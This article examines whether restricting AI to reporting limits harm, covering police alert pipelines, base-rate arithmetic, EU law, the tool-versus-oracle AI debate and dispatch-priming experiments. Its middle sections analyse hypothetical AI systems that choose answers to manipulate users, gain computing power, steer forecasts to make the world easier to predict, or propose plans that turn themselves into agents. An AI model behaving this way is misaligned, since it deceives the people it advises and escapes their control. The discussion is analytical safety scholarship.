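# Does limiting an AI system to reporting limit the harm it can cause?

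## What a reporting-only system is and why it is thought safe

A reporting-only system is a computer system whose only output is information for people, such as an alert, a score, a forecast or an answer to a question. People decide what to do with it. Burglar alarms, credit scores, flood warnings and chatbots that can only talk all work this way. Many people consider such systems low-risk because they cannot act, and some writers on AI safety have proposed building very powerful AI the same way. How much the restriction improves safety depends on what happens after a report arrives.

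### From sensor to officer

An automated police alert begins when a sensor, such as a camera or a gunshot-detection microphone, records something in a public place. Software compares the recording with patterns from earlier recordings and scores how closely they match. If the score passes a threshold that someone set in advance, the software sends an alert. In some services, an employee then has a short time to check the recording and confirm or dismiss the alert. Unless it is dismissed, the alert goes to a dispatch centre, where a dispatcher or a standing rule assigns it a dispatch priority, which determines how fast police go and which other calls wait. The dispatcher tells officers in a patrol car where to go and what to expect. When they arrive, they look for anyone who fits what they were told. They may stop that person, search them or draw a weapon, or they may find an empty street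 and leave.

The software only sent a message, and people did everything else. But the message changed along the way. A match score of, say, 0.8 became an alert that left out the score, then a line on a dispatcher's screen, then a sentence on the radio. The officers at the end of the chain had probably never seen the score or the recording, and they had the least time to ask about either.

### The terms

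An alert is a report that arrives unasked, to say that something needing a response may be happening. An answer waits for a question.

Writers on AI safety have names for more ambitious designs of this kind. Tool AI computes and displays results for a user to act on, and does not act itself. LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, whose example was Google Maps, which plots a route for the user to drive. Oracle AI is a powerful AI that its builders confine to answering questions. Both differ from an agent, which chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal.

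Whether a system is reporting-only depends partly on the arrangements around the software, which a customer can change without changing the software itself. If an alarm company wires its detector to the door locks, the detector still only sends a signal, but the locks close without anyone deciding to close them, so the combined system is no longer reporting-only. A dispatch centre that sends a car to every alert as a rule comes close to this, because a person drives the car but nobody decides whether to send it.

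### Three claims that travel together

People who call these systems safe usually have one of three claims in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

The most modest of the three claims is that the system cannot do harm by its own acts. This is true by definition, since its only act is sending the report. It is the only claim that the restriction guarantees.

A bolder claim is that a person will catch the system's errors. This depends on the people involved, so it may be true in one control room and false in another. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, disputes it as a general rule. Its example from policing is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to sort people by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or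 rehabilitation, but they frequently went along with the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. But frequent agreement is not enough to show this, because officers would also agree frequently with a tool that was usually right. Showing bias would require knowing how often they followed it when it was wrong, and the paper doesn't include that figure.

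The EDPS is more persuasive on authority, where it argues that an operator may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. A dispatcher has this reason to hesitate, because cancelling a true alert may leave a victim without help, while sending a car to a false one takes up half an hour of someone else's shift.

Another argument for the safety of reporting-only systems is that a system that takes no actions has no reason to steer anyone. This is true of a smoke detector, but it is much less obvious for a system trained on what people did after reading its output. That training could favour reports that influence people over reports that are accurate, even if the system can do nothing but report.

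Each claim can be false while the others are true. A chatbot that its developers tuned to keep users coming back takes no actions of its own, and its users may be quite good at spotting its factual errors, but it may well steer them. A credit score isn't designed to steer anyone, but a bank clerk may still never question it.

### Adding up the harm

A rough sum keeps these apart. The harm to expect from a system over a year is:

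- the harm of its own acts,
- plus the number of true reports, times the chance that a person acts on one, times the harm of that act,
- plus the number of false reports, times the chance that a person acts on one, times the harm of that act,
- plus the number of all reports, times the cost of the attention that each one takes.

Restricting a system to reporting eliminates the harm it could do through its own actions, but it doesn't reduce harm from other sources. For many systems, the restriction removes almost no harm, because nobody was proposing to give them the means to do much harm directly.

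Putting a person between the report and the action may still reduce harm, because an agent would have acted on every report it generated, whereas a person ignores some. But that reduction comes from the person's judgement, and its size depends on how well the person can tell true reports from false ones. This is why the sum treats true and false reports separately. If people act on 90 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones, their review filters out most of the false reports and keeps most of the true ones. If they act on 90 per cent of both, it mostly adds delay. Discarding many alerts is little evidence of good judgement, since a reviewer who discarded half of them by coin toss would also lose about half of the true ones.

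True reports belong in the sum because acting on accurate information can also cause harm. Police on their way to a real burglary may hit a pedestrian, or shoot a burglar who was about to give up. The harm of acting on a true report is net of any benefit, and it is often negative because the response usually does more good than damage.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on press reports, and identifies six ways that deploying AI leads to harm. Errors and malfunctions of the AI are only one of them. Others include failures of human oversight, in which the person and the machine together get it wrong, and integration harm, in which putting a system into a particular setting does unintended damage there. Many of the cases involved simple single-purpose systems, and the risk of harm has so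 far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities. Because journalists choose which incidents to cover, the cases show that these kinds of harm occur but are a poor guide to how common each one is. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is under-represented because it is less spectacular than misuse.

The attention that reports require is easy to overlook because each report takes little of it. Officers who are checking an empty street are unavailable elsewhere. People who have answered many false alerts may also start to respond slowly to all alerts, including the true ones.

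In the calculation so far, the number of reports and the share that are true depend on the world and on the quality of the detector. The claim about motive matters because, if training has made a system favour reports that get a reaction, both also depend on that reaction, and an estimate from past performance may no longer hold.

### Why a good detector can send mostly false alerts

The number of false reports depends on the system's precision, which is the share of its alerts that are correct, and on the base rate, which is how common the event is among everything the system examines. People regularly confuse both with the detector's error rate, which is the figure vendors tend to advertise.

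A hypothetical detector listens for break-ins at shops. In a year it examines one million sound clips, of which 100 come from break-ins, so the base rate is one in ten thousand. It picks up 99 per cent of the break-ins and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the other clips.

| Invented example | Break-in | No break-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| No alert | 1 | 998,900 | 998,901 |
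| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99.9 per cent of the clips correctly, but only 99 of its 1,099 alerts are true, a precision of 9 per cent. The other 1,000 send somebody to a shop where nothing has happened.

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real events that the detector picks up, and *f* for the share of non-events that it wrongly flags. Then

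precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, non-events are so numerous that even a very small *f* can produce far more false alerts than true ones. If one clip in a hundred were a break-in, the same detector's precision would rise to 91 per cent. To reach even 50 per cent in the original setting, the maker would have to cut the false-flag rate about tenfold, to one in ten thousand. A vendor's accuracy figure from a test with equal numbers of events and non-events is therefore a very poor guide to how many of the alerts a police force receives will be real.

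Suppose a capable human reviewer checks the alerts first and, to use invented numbers again, dismisses 800 of the 1,000 false ones and, by mistake, 10 of the 99 true ones. Police now go to 289 shops instead of 1,099, but they still find nothing at 200 of them. If each of those 200 visits carries some small chance that an officer mistakes the owner for the burglar, the expected harm is 200 times that chance times the harm of the mistake, even though the system only sent alerts.

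Nobody can fill in the table for a real system, because missed events leave no record in it and false alerts are hard to identify. A false alert reports something that did not happen. An unconfirmed alert is one after which no evidence was found, which may be because nothing happened or because the burglar ran off before the police came. Counting every unconfirmed alert as false makes a system look worse than it is, while counting only the alerts proved false makes it look better than it is, probably by a lot.

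### Compared with what

These totals are useful mainly when compared with what would have happened without the system. For police alerts, the alternative is often a phone call from a member of the public.

If neighbours and shopkeepers already phone in 60 of the 100 break-ins, the detector adds about 40 that the police would not otherwise have heard about, plus any benefit from reporting the rest faster. Without a reviewer, it also produces 1,000 false alerts, or 25 for each extra break-in. Whether the extra reports justify the false alerts depends on what happens during the police visits, and reasonable people could disagree.

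An automated alert can also do less harm than a phone call from a witness. Callers misjudge what they see, and some lie. A call can send armed officers to an innocent person just as an alert can, so an alert that replaces a worse report reduces harm. But a dispatcher can ask a caller how many people there are, what they are holding and whether they are still in sight. With a sensor alert, there is usually no one to ask. And if neighbours stop phoning because they assume the detector will report the incident, the loss of their calls counts against the detector.

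Comparing a reporting-only system with an agent that has the same sensors addresses only the narrower question of whether the system should control locks or motors. A reporting-only system can do less harm than the agent and still do more harm than having no system.

### European law relies on the claim and disputes it

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains a version of the safety claim. Its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, among them assessing people's creditworthiness and dispatching emergency services, and providers of such systems take on extensive duties. Article 6(3) offers a way out. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system is not high-risk where it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At least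 one of four conditions has to apply:

- the system is intended for a narrow procedural task;
- it is intended to improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it is intended to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and not to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it is intended for a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

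A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever else is true of it.

Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this rule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds three paragraphs to Article 6, all on product safety, and simplifies registration for systems that use the exemption. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, shows paragraph 3 unchanged. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses, however, have been delayed until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the same date.

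So the law treats a report as low-risk if it does not sway the decision, and having a human make the decision is not enough. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a listed use, and that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a human in the process. The human's role can at most help to show that one of the four conditions applies. Software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but software that produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case does not, because the Commission takes it to play a decisive role. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

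The European Commission draws fine distinctions between emergency alert systems. It classes software as high-risk if it listens to emergency calls waiting in a queue and flags the life-threatening ones to a call-taker, even though the call-taker still makes the decision. Software that alerts responders to an emergency nobody has phoned in is high-risk only if its provider specifically intends it for deciding when or where to send them. A sensor alert sold as a dispatch tool would therefore be high-risk, but the identical alert sold as information might not be. The general part of the guidelines closes some of this gap by counting sales material as evidence of a system's purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes the excluded use. The provider still makes the first assessment itself, subject to checks and fines from the authorities.

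The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the reporting-only defence in a case about credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a third party negative information about a woman, OQ, and the third party then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

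EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. The judges held that a score could be such a decision even when a bank has the last word. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. Where a score "plays a determining role" in this way, producing it is itself a decision, which the law prohibits unless one of a few exceptions applies.

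The CJEU also considered the opposite reading, that the score is only a preparatory step and the bank alone makes the decision. It rejected this reading because the agency would then not have to explain its reasoning, and the bank could not explain it either, since the bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

The SCHUFA ruling is narrower than its fame suggests. It took the German court's finding about banks as given, and it concerns scores about identifiable people, so it probably doesn't cover an alert about a noise at an address. Its test is still more demanding for sellers of reports than the one in Article 6(3), because it depends on how heavily recipients rely on the output, which no provider can settle in advance. Article 6(3) depends largely on how the provider intends the output to be used, which the provider can mostly settle in its own documents.

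## The theoretical dispute over tool AI and oracle AI

A decade before the SCHUFA ruling, people who worried about superhuman AI were already arguing over the same defence, and whether a machine far more capable than any person would be safe if it only gave advice.

### Karnofsky's proposal

The Singularity Institute, a small research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a superhuman AI to pursue some goal so effectively that nobody could stop it. The institute therefore worked on how to give such an AI a goal that would be acceptable to people. While assessing the institute in 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that a superhuman AI had to pursue a goal in this way.

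Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) debated the question by phone and then over six weeks of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought the institute's work was important. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of each possible action couldn't simply report them, and he sketched a program that would. The program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data, and scores each outcome against the user's wishes. It then reports the highest-scoring action but has no code to carry it out.

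Karnofsky (2012) made the argument on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, using Google Maps as an example. Google Maps scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that the software is not trying to maximise any single quantity, so it has no reason to trick the driver. An agent would do the same calculation and differ only in the next instruction, which would be to carry out the best action instead of summarising the calculation for the user.

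Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle. In the discussions Karnofsky had seen, an oracle was usually a hostile AI that its keepers confined and hoped to control by force. Sometimes it was an AI whose builders had given it the goal of answering helpfully, but specifying that goal seemed about as hard as the problem the institute was already working on. In Karnofsky's view, a tool has no goals, so nobody needs to confine it or make it friendly.

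Tool AI appealed partly because of pessimism about the alternative, an agent designed to be friendly. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design of a supposedly friendly agent, because everything would depend on an untested theory. With a tool, people could see what a goal would lead to before giving it to a system that acts.

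### The replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied the same year. LessWrong summarises his reply as a list of ways in which tool AI is also hard to specify and make safe. His general complaint was that Karnofsky's sketch gave short names to the hardest parts.

No computer can check every possible action, and even a route planner skips most routes. A planner has to use shortcuts to find promising plans, so its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on what the user wants. For very hard problems, it would also have to invent new methods. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's cube. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own software, not just plug data into a known formula.

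The line that reports the result is also harder to write than it looks. The full reason for a chess program's move is a tree of billions of positions, which no player can read. To explain something that complicated usefully, a system has to model the user and choose among possible explanations by predicting what each would lead the user to believe. Its builders set out only to display a calculation, but they have then written a program that selects outputs for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky concluded that tools might still turn out to be the best design, but that the people building them would need much the same expertise as people building agents.

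Tallinn worried more about how the system calculates an answer than about how it displays one. To answer a difficult question, a powerful system might seize more computing power or run experiments in the world, and the sketch excluded this only by assuming that the prediction step has no side effects. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect side effects, since people can imagine the results of an action without performing it, and a computer running a similar method on better hardware could do the same.

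Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Karnofsky objected that they had assumed without argument that the oracle would be an agent with a goal. Several of the classic fears depend on that assumption. For example, an oracle whose goal is a good record over many questions has a motive to steer its users towards easy ones, or to make the world simpler so that it is easier to predict, while a program without that goal has no such motive.

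Karnofsky's argument therefore holds only if programmers can separate calculating from executing, the calculation has no side effects, nobody has optimised the report for what the user does next, and users leave out the execution step. The critics need only one of these conditions to fail, but their most dramatic scenarios also require the system to pursue a goal across many answers. Neither side could settle the dispute by argument, because it depends on how people end up building AI.

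Later developments have gone against Karnofsky's expectations on that question. Karnofsky told Tallinn that superhuman chess programs had come from people writing the right algorithm, not from software that taught itself from the rules alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess from the rules alone. Today's language models also come from training, an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. No programmer wrote separate steps for calculating and summarising, so nobody can read the code to check that the summarising step isn't designed to mislead. Whether such a system has a reason to deceive anyone depends largely on what its training rewarded.

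### Wrong answers and misused ones

Even if all of Karnofsky's premises hold, the tool's answers may be wrong, as he accepted, because a tool can misread a question and rank a bad option first. How well users are protected then depends on how easily they can check the answers. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but a doctor given a genetic sequence that is said to code for a cancer-curing protein may have no way to confirm this without making the protein and testing it. A summary can also be accurate in every line yet omit the one drawback its reader would have cared about. People tend to check a source less as they come to trust it, so a tool that is nearly always right may do its worst damage after long use.

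Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that a correct answer can also do harm because of who asked for it. Karnofsky called a powerful tool "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the machine doing so. Karnofsky thought the tool would be safe in the hands of a well-meaning user who accepted checks by other people.

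This is a large concession, because it means that true reports cause the harm and that greater accuracy makes it worse. Leaving the action to a person provides no protection, because that person is the danger. The same is true on a small scale when a people-search website gives a stalker the right address.

### Answers chosen for their effect

A correct answer to an honest user can still do harm if the system selected it for its influence. Software that advises patients on treatment could work in two ways. It could predict how long the patient would live under each treatment, list the figures, and leave the choice to the patient. Or it could predict how long the patient would live after reading each message it might display, and display the one with the longest predicted survival.

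If frightened patients accept surgery and live longer, the messaging version will exaggerate the danger of refusing surgery, because a frightening message scores higher than a balanced one. It will do this even though nobody told it to manipulate people. It could do so with no memory and no plans beyond the current screen, so removing long-term goals would not prevent it.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the same distinction. Optimising for results favours manipulating the client's decision, but optimising for results on the assumption that the client takes a given action doesn't have to. An oracle can therefore offer a list of options with the projected costs, benefits and risks of each. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky if builders adopt this design, though Drexler concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. A company that measures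 success by how many customers follow its software's advice has chosen the kind of optimisation that favours manipulation, perhaps without noticing.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a forecast that isn't chosen to please or frighten anyone can change the outcome it predicts, because people act on it. Such a forecast is called a performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea a mathematical form. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when police go where a model predicts crime and deter it.

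Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a harmless display, can cause harm because people act on what it shows. The essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic it is describing and sometimes makes an area much worse to drive in.

A linear example shows how this works. Suppose a model forecasts how many offences police will record on a street next month. Without any forecast they would record *b*. Each forecast offence brings extra patrols, which change the number recorded by *k*. If the forecast is *p*, then

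recorded offences = *b* + *kp*.

The forecast comes true when *p* = *b* + *kp*, which gives

*p* = *b* / (1 − *k*).

In this example, *b* = 20. The value of *k* might be 0.5 if patrols mostly find offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, or −0.5 if they mostly deter offenders. Each month the department uses the previous month's count as its new forecast.

| Invented example, *b* = 20 | Forecast, *k* = 0.5 | Recorded | Forecast, *k* = −0.5 | Recorded |
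|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Month 2 | 30 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| Month 3 | 35 | 37.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Eventually | 40 | 40 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Each month multiplies the remaining gap by *k*, so the forecasts settle whenever *k* is between −1 and 1. When *k* is 0.5, they settle at 40, and from then on the forecast is exactly right every month. An auditor who compared forecasts with records would find no errors, even though half of the offences were recorded only because of the forecast. At *k* = 0.9, the forecast would settle at 200, ten times the original figure, and would be just as accurate. If *k* reaches 1, no forecast can come true, and the numbers climb until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of officers, stops them.

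Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of resting place a stable point. A model is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the data that the world produces once people act on that model. Retraining it on fresh data then returns the same model. The paper proves that repeated retraining converges on a stable point if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly a bowl with one bottom) and the world doesn't react too sharply to small changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle.

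Stability guarantees little about a model's accuracy. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the model with the largest error of all, once the model's own effects are counted. A model can also sometimes reduce its error by making the world easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose it would land heads 60 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and that every 10 percentage points added to the forecast add 2 to the true chance of heads. The stable forecast is 62.5 per cent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. A forecast of 66.7 per cent exaggerates the true chance but has a slightly smaller average squared error, because it raises that chance to 63.3 per cent and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

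| Numbers applied to the coin example of Perdomo and colleagues | Forecast | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Smallest error | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The gap is tiny, but it matters for the claim that a system which cannot act has no reason to steer anyone. Ordinary retraining would lead to the honest forecast, because each round compares candidate models on existing data, so no candidate gets credit for changing the coin. A developer who deployed several versions and kept the one with the smallest live error would end up with the one that exaggerates. For this reason, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, where a model predicts well because it has found a pattern, from steering, where it does so because it has pushed people into one. Designs such as counterfactual oracles,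 low-bandwidth oracles and Scientist AI are meant to limit steering or remove the incentive for it.

Some questions also have several answers that would each come true if announced. If a forecaster whom everybody trusts announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the forecaster announces that the bank is sound, they leave their money in and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so training for accuracy doesn't favor the harmless one. Something else determines which one the system gives, possibly an accident of how the software searches. For a powerful oracle, this seems a more serious problem than lying, because every answer it gave could pass a fact-check.

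Many performative predictions do good. If a flood warning leads people to evacuate a valley in time, fewer die than the warning forecast.

### An accurate model that harms patients

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a medical prediction model can keep ranking patients correctly, or even get better at it, while its use makes some of them worse off.

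In their hypothetical motivating case, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to limit it to the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the people it would have helped.

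An example with invented numbers illustrates what a quality check would find. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Invented example with equal groups | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
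| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients in the fast-growing group have died, and the model's AUC has gone up because the policy has widened the difference between the groups. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC cannot fall when a hospital that used to treat everyone starts treating only patients with a good predicted outcome, provided the treatment never does net harm. Any patients who would have benefited from the treatment they lost are worse off.

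"Accurate" here means good at ranking patients. The hospital could have noticed a change by checking the model's calibration, meaning whether 40 per cent of the patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. In the example, only 20 per cent do. But poor calibration doesn't show whether the model did harm. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, the predictions also turn out wrong, even though the patients benefited. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for their decisions.

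The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody. The paper's simulations show that the problem doesn't require extreme treatment effects, but they cannot show how many hospitals have it. The result does establish that good accuracy after deployment is not evidence of benefit. To learn whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare patients treated with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial.

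Real medical practice has the same structure. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* discusses a possible rule for ECMO, a scarce therapy in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If hospitals denied it to patients with less than a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival, a group that fell below that threshold would stay there. Even if the therapy improved enough to save them, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

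*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) considers the harder case of coma, in which doctors may withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patient then dies whether or not the prediction was right, so the prediction is recorded as correct either way. A reporting-only system trained on those records would learn from its own mistakes as if they were correct predictions.

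### Whether a tool stays a tool

Everything so far assumes that people leave the tool as it is, but Tallinn doubted that they would. Anyone could attach what Tallinn called a trivial "master" program, which repeatedly asks the tool for the best next step and carries it out. Tallinn's example was a program that keeps asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy but didn't expect people to do it before they were confident that it was safe. Karnofsky wrote that connecting Google Maps to the controls of a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

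Gwern argues that people will be strongly tempted to turn tool AIs into agents, because they want tasks done rather than advice on how to do them. A person who has to approve each step also slows everything down, and this matters more as the machine improves. If human approval takes half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the overall speed. At some point the person may stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, human judgement at first improved on the machine's choices. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

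Gwern also holds that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because many of the "actions" Gwern lists, such as concentrating on one part of an image, take place inside the computation and affect nobody. A system that only reports can do these too. For cases where outside data would help, Karnofsky had already suggested that the tool could recommend collecting them and leave the decision to a person. That would be slower, so agents would still have an economic advantage.

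Stuart Armstrong, one of the three writers on oracles, reached a similar conclusion by considering what good advice would contain. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that must find the best plan for some goal using the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might not include this as an explicit step. It might have this result as a side effect, or arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

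Commenters were unconvinced by Armstrong's argument. One objected that a tool instructed to do something and then stop would stop. Armstrong answered that the tool could stop as instructed after suggesting a plan that, if followed, would turn it into an agent. Another noted that new tools develop from older ones, none of which had turned themselves into agents, and asked him to define the point at which this would start. Armstrong conceded that his claim was certain only in a toy example and that extending it to the real world would take much more work. The argument also assumes that the tool's owner will follow the plan, but an owner who doesn't want an agent can refuse. One commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time.

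Drexler gives the fullest reply to both arguments. He argues that AI develops as a collection of services, some of which are agents, and that general-purpose agents offer no compelling advantage over the collection. He also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that human oversight adds value rather than just taking time.

Events have favoured Gwern on the main point. For several years language models did little but produce text, and they were useful for a wide range of tasks, which fits Karnofsky's picture better than the institute's. Then developers put them in a loop, in which an ordinary program runs the commands in a model's text and feeds the results back to the model as its next input. This is almost exactly Tallinn's master program. By late 2026 AI agents were in wide use, above all for writing software, and self-driving taxis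 had been carrying passengers for years. People adopted these systems because they wanted the work done, without the machine recommendation that Armstrong's argument supposes. Drexler's claim about strategic decisions has held up better, since giving an agent a programming job is quite different from letting it decide what the company should make.

A police alert is easy to change in the same way because it already contains a location. A police force can link its gunshot detectors to street cameras so that the nearest camera turns towards that location before anyone reads the alert. Sending the location to a drone in a rooftop dock takes little more work. As with the alarm wired to the door locks, the combined system is no longer reporting-only if the drone takes off without an operator's approval, even if a pilot takes over in the air.

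Gwern's point about delay suggests that the pressure to skip checks will be greatest where responses are fastest. Suppose that checking an alert takes 30 seconds. Skipping the check would save about 8 per cent of a six-minute patrol car response, but a third of a 90-second drone response.

Removing that decision might not make things worse. If a drone reaches a street before the officers do and shows them that it is empty, they can slow down or turn back. But if it shows them a man running, a minute after they heard that someone had fired a gun, they may think he is the shooter.

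## Simulator experiments on dispatch information and the decision to shoot

Researchers can test whether a report of a gun changes what officers see by telling officers different things before showing them all the same scene. They call it dispatch priming when what officers hear on the way influences what they perceive and do on arrival. Much of this research refers to Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old whom a police officer shot and killed in Cleveland, Ohio, in November 2014.

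### The broadcast about Tamir Rice

According to the US Justice Department, a man called 911 to report a "guy with a pistol" pointing it at people in a playground. He said the person was "probably a juvenile" and the gun "probably fake", though he also found the scene very frightening. Fox News' *911 dispatcher in Tamir Rice case suspended for 8 days* reported that the call-taker did not pass these doubts on to the dispatcher who was speaking to the officers, and that the police chief later suspended the call-taker for breaking protocol. The dispatcher gave the call the highest priority and told the officers that a black male on a swing kept pulling out a gun and pointing it at people. An officer fired twice, less than two seconds after opening the car door.

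Most of the broadcast fairly summarized what the caller had seen, but it misled the officers by leaving out his doubts, much as an automated alert may leave out the match score. The priority code may have added to the impression of danger. The criminologist Jessica Gillooly found that officers at the scene are about 42 percentage points more likely to code some kinds of call as high priority if the call-taker did so first (quoted in Council on Criminal Justice, 2024).

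We can't tell from this case whether the missing words caused the shooting. Tamir's toy looked almost exactly like a real pistol, and both officers said he was reaching for it. Their car had also slid about 40 feet on wet ground, which left them very close to him. Officers who had heard "probably fake" might have parked further away and called out to him, or they might have done the same as these two.

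### Taylor's experiment

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, directly tested how dispatch information affects the decision to shoot. According to an article reposted on dagblog, the experiment came about because he learned that the dispatch information about Tamir was wrong. He told the TV station WRTV that he had also noticed how much a small piece of early information could change the outcome when he ran training simulations.

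Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, randomly assigned 306 active officers to different versions of a call. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the procedure. Each officer stood alone in front of a blank screen with a laser training pistol and heard a dispatcher describe a possible trespass by a white man who was walking around a house and looking in the windows. About a third heard nothing more, another third heard an update that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone.

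The screen then showed a man who matched the description, facing the officer with a hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds, he quickly pulled his hand out. About half of the officers saw him holding a phone, which he pointed at them as if to film them, and the rest saw him holding a handgun.

| What the officer heard | Shot when the man drew a phone | Shot when the man drew a gun |
|---|---|---|
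| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| No update | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

The false report of a gun raised mistaken shootings by 34 percentage points, and the correct report of a phone lowered them by 22, a gap of 56 points between the two updates. The university's press release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), gives the same three figures for the phone.

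The 306 officers were spread over six combinations of message and scene, so each percentage rests on about 50 people, and the true effect of the false report could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 52 points. Even the low end of that range is a problem for anyone who relies on the officer to catch the error. Officers who had no update and officers who had heard about a gun both shot every man with a gun. But those without an update shot 28 per cent of the men with phones, while those who had heard about a gun shot 62 per cent, so the false report made officers worse at the check that was supposed to catch it.

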